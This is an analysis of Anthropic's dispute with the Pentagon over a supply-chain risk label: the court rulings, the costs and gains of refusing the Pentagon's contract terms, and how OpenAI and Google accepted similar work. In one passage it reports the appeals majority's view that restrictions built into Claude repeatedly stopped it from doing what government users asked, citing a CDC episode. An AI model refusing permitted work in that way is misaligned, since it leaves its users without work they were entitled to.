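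According to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and thought it unimportant. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

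The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The law Lin considered covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, and she did not think this described an American supplier that criticised the government. The appeals court was considering the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which refers to "any person". Lin was also reviewing much wider penalties, including the ban on unrelated business with defence contractors. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but does little to explain why it would tell a boot manufacturer to stop too.

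The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin replied in effect that all such models are black boxes, so this did not make Anthropic a special risk. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company that displeased it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty among contractors.

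Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it did, but that was the majority's view, so the summary appears to be missing a "not".

The table shows where each measure stood in late November 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked by Lin |
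| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Upheld by the appeals court, 2-1 |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases are suggestive, but they are a very small sample.

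### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic's longest-lasting loss has been its business with the Pentagon. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to its statement in Fortune (2026). It also said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Even if Anthropic wins in court, it will have to compete with suppliers whose products the department's staff now use.

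Civilian agencies reacted just as quickly, but for some of them the break was short. About a dozen, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting off Claude within days of Trump's order. NASA ended at least some access in early March, but by mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited, both NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency's use is remarkable because the agency is part of the Pentagon. Lin's injunction in March had lifted the general ban but did not require anyone to use Anthropic's products, so the agencies presumably wanted Mythos.

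The administration was still divided in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and a day later Michael announced that the company remained a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The designation alarmed business customers at first, and more than 100 asked Anthropic what it meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. These facts come from Anthropic's court declarations, but the government did not dispute them.

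The uncertainty also affected companies that had built products on Claude. In May the design software maker Figma warned its investors that it might lose government sales, because the AI features it sold to federal agencies ran on Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)). Such a company has no say in the dispute and may choose a less controversial supplier next time.

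Anthropic's largest estimate of its losses is hard to check. The company told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but this forecast assumed the penalties would stay in force, and Lin suspended them after less than a month. Anthropic also had an interest in a high figure, since it was asking the court for protection. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions.

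Even if the forecast was too high, the penalties were probably a much bigger threat than the loss of the contract. A loss of $3 billion would be 30 times the most Anthropic could have earned in a year from its agreement with the Pentagon. Most of that damage would have come from frightened contractors and civilian customers.

Anthropic's total revenue grew fourteenfold in a year and shows no sign of serious harm. But the half-year figure includes two months before the designation, and it can't show how fast the company would have grown without the dispute. Demand for AI was rising quickly, and programmers were buying Anthropic's coding assistant in large numbers. The dispute could have cost the company a billion dollars in sales without the loss being visible in the total.

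Anthropic still listed the dispute as a risk in the prospectus it published in October. According to Nolan, the company warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. An earlier Business Standard article, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), reports a similar warning about lost revenue. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic spent about 94 pages on risks. The company considered the danger real enough to disclose, but the warning doesn't indicate how much business it expected to lose.

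### What refusing may have gained it

Consumers responded the day after Trump's order. On 28 February, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, according to LightSource. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent that day from the day before, after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

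Both figures are for a single day. The store ranking reflects recent downloads, so it is weak evidence of how many people were using Claude a month later. The uninstall figure is large partly because few people delete ChatGPT on a normal day, and a fourfold increase in a small number can still be tiny compared with hundreds of millions of users. Approval of Anthropic's position is only one possible explanation for its downloads. The president had just made the company front-page news, and it had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, so some people who had never heard of Claude may have downloaded it out of curiosity.

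Anthropic also gained allies. In April, 15 groups filed briefs supporting it in the appeals court, including former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties organisations, technology trade associations, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon. People who file briefs are a poor sample of public opinion, and many of these supporters had their own reasons to fear a government that could punish a supplier so severely. But the support suggests that Anthropic's refusal did it little harm within its own industry.

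Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare may also have helped it recruit. The RAND survey of software engineers suggests that many would support the ban. No published figures show how many people joined the company, or stayed, because of it.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. According to the extracts it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after heavy criticism, the company added a statement that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had rushed the announcement.

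OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on rules that the government can change. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, the contract would presumably allow more. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same whatever the Pentagon did, which was what Hegseth objected to.

OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic. It runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, with its own safety checks and security-cleared staff involved, whereas Anthropic had a stricter contract but could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's employees, but he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge. Which approach restrains an army more depends on whether OpenAI's staff would notice a prohibited use and be willing to stop it, and nobody outside the classified systems can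 check that.

At least one senior employee left OpenAI over the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said the company should have thought harder about surveillance and autonomous weapons before signing. There was no wave of resignations large enough to hurt a company of OpenAI's size. The uninstalls also seem to have been brief, since there is no sign that they slowed the company's growth for long.

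Google agreed to similar work that spring and kept the agreement despite the staff letter that followed. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so even a $200 million military contract would have been about 0.05 percent of that. The company evidently thought that good relations with the government, or the chance of much larger contracts, outweighed the risk of protest.

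Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, because OpenAI, Google and several other rivals were willing to sign. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that it would not. At most, the refusal delayed some projects and prompted public debate about the two restrictions. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had a similar result. A company can prevent its own product from being used in a way it considers wrong, but it needs Congress, or agreement among its competitors, to prevent that use altogether.

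### When refusing costs more than accepting

What a company gains or loses depends mainly on how much of its revenue is military and on whether the government only stops buying from it or also punishes it. The table compares two imaginary companies, on the assumptions that accepting the Pentagon's terms drives away 1 percent of civilian business and that a full set of penalties would cost the larger company $3 billion.

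| | General AI company | Defence startup |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $30 billion | $100 million |
| Military part of it | $100 million | $90 million |
| Loss from accepting | $299 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss from refusing, without penalties | $100 million | $90 million |
| Expected loss from refusing, with a one-in-ten chance of penalties | $400 million | At least $90 million |

The startup cannot afford to refuse in any of these cases, because it would lose nine-tenths of its revenue. It also has almost no civilian customers who might object to the work. It can still decide which products to develop, but it has little control over how its main customer uses them.

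The general AI company should refuse if it expects to lose only the contract. If penalties are more than about 7 percent likely, refusing is no longer the better choice, even though the contract is tiny. This makes a designation useful to the government as a warning to other suppliers, whether or not courts uphold it.

The assumed loss of 1 percent of civilian business from accepting a military contract may be too high. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI or Google lost that much. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the company in the table loses about $30 million by accepting, which is less than it would lose by giving up the contract. On the evidence so far, accepting has cost large AI companies less than refusing, although Anthropic has shown that a fast-growing company can survive the cost of refusing.

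Anthropic may also be a special case. It has always presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, so it could have lost more customers and employees by abandoning its restrictions than Google lost by doing the same. It also had Mythos, which several agencies wanted despite the dispute. A smaller AI company with an easily replaced product would have had less to bargain with, and might not have been able to afford two lawsuits.

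Companies that earn perhaps a third of their revenue from the military are in the most difficult position, because they depend on both military and civilian customers. Their investors already had to worry about whether the Pentagon would buy enough. After Anthropic's experience, they also have to worry that a good customer can become hostile within a week, and that a company's other customers may then leave too.

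The rehearing request could change how much an AI company risks by refusing the Pentagon's terms. If the full court overturns the September ruling, the company would risk little more than the contract itself. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can also bar all its contractors from using the company's products in their military work. Two of the three judges considered such a refusal sufficient reason to do so.
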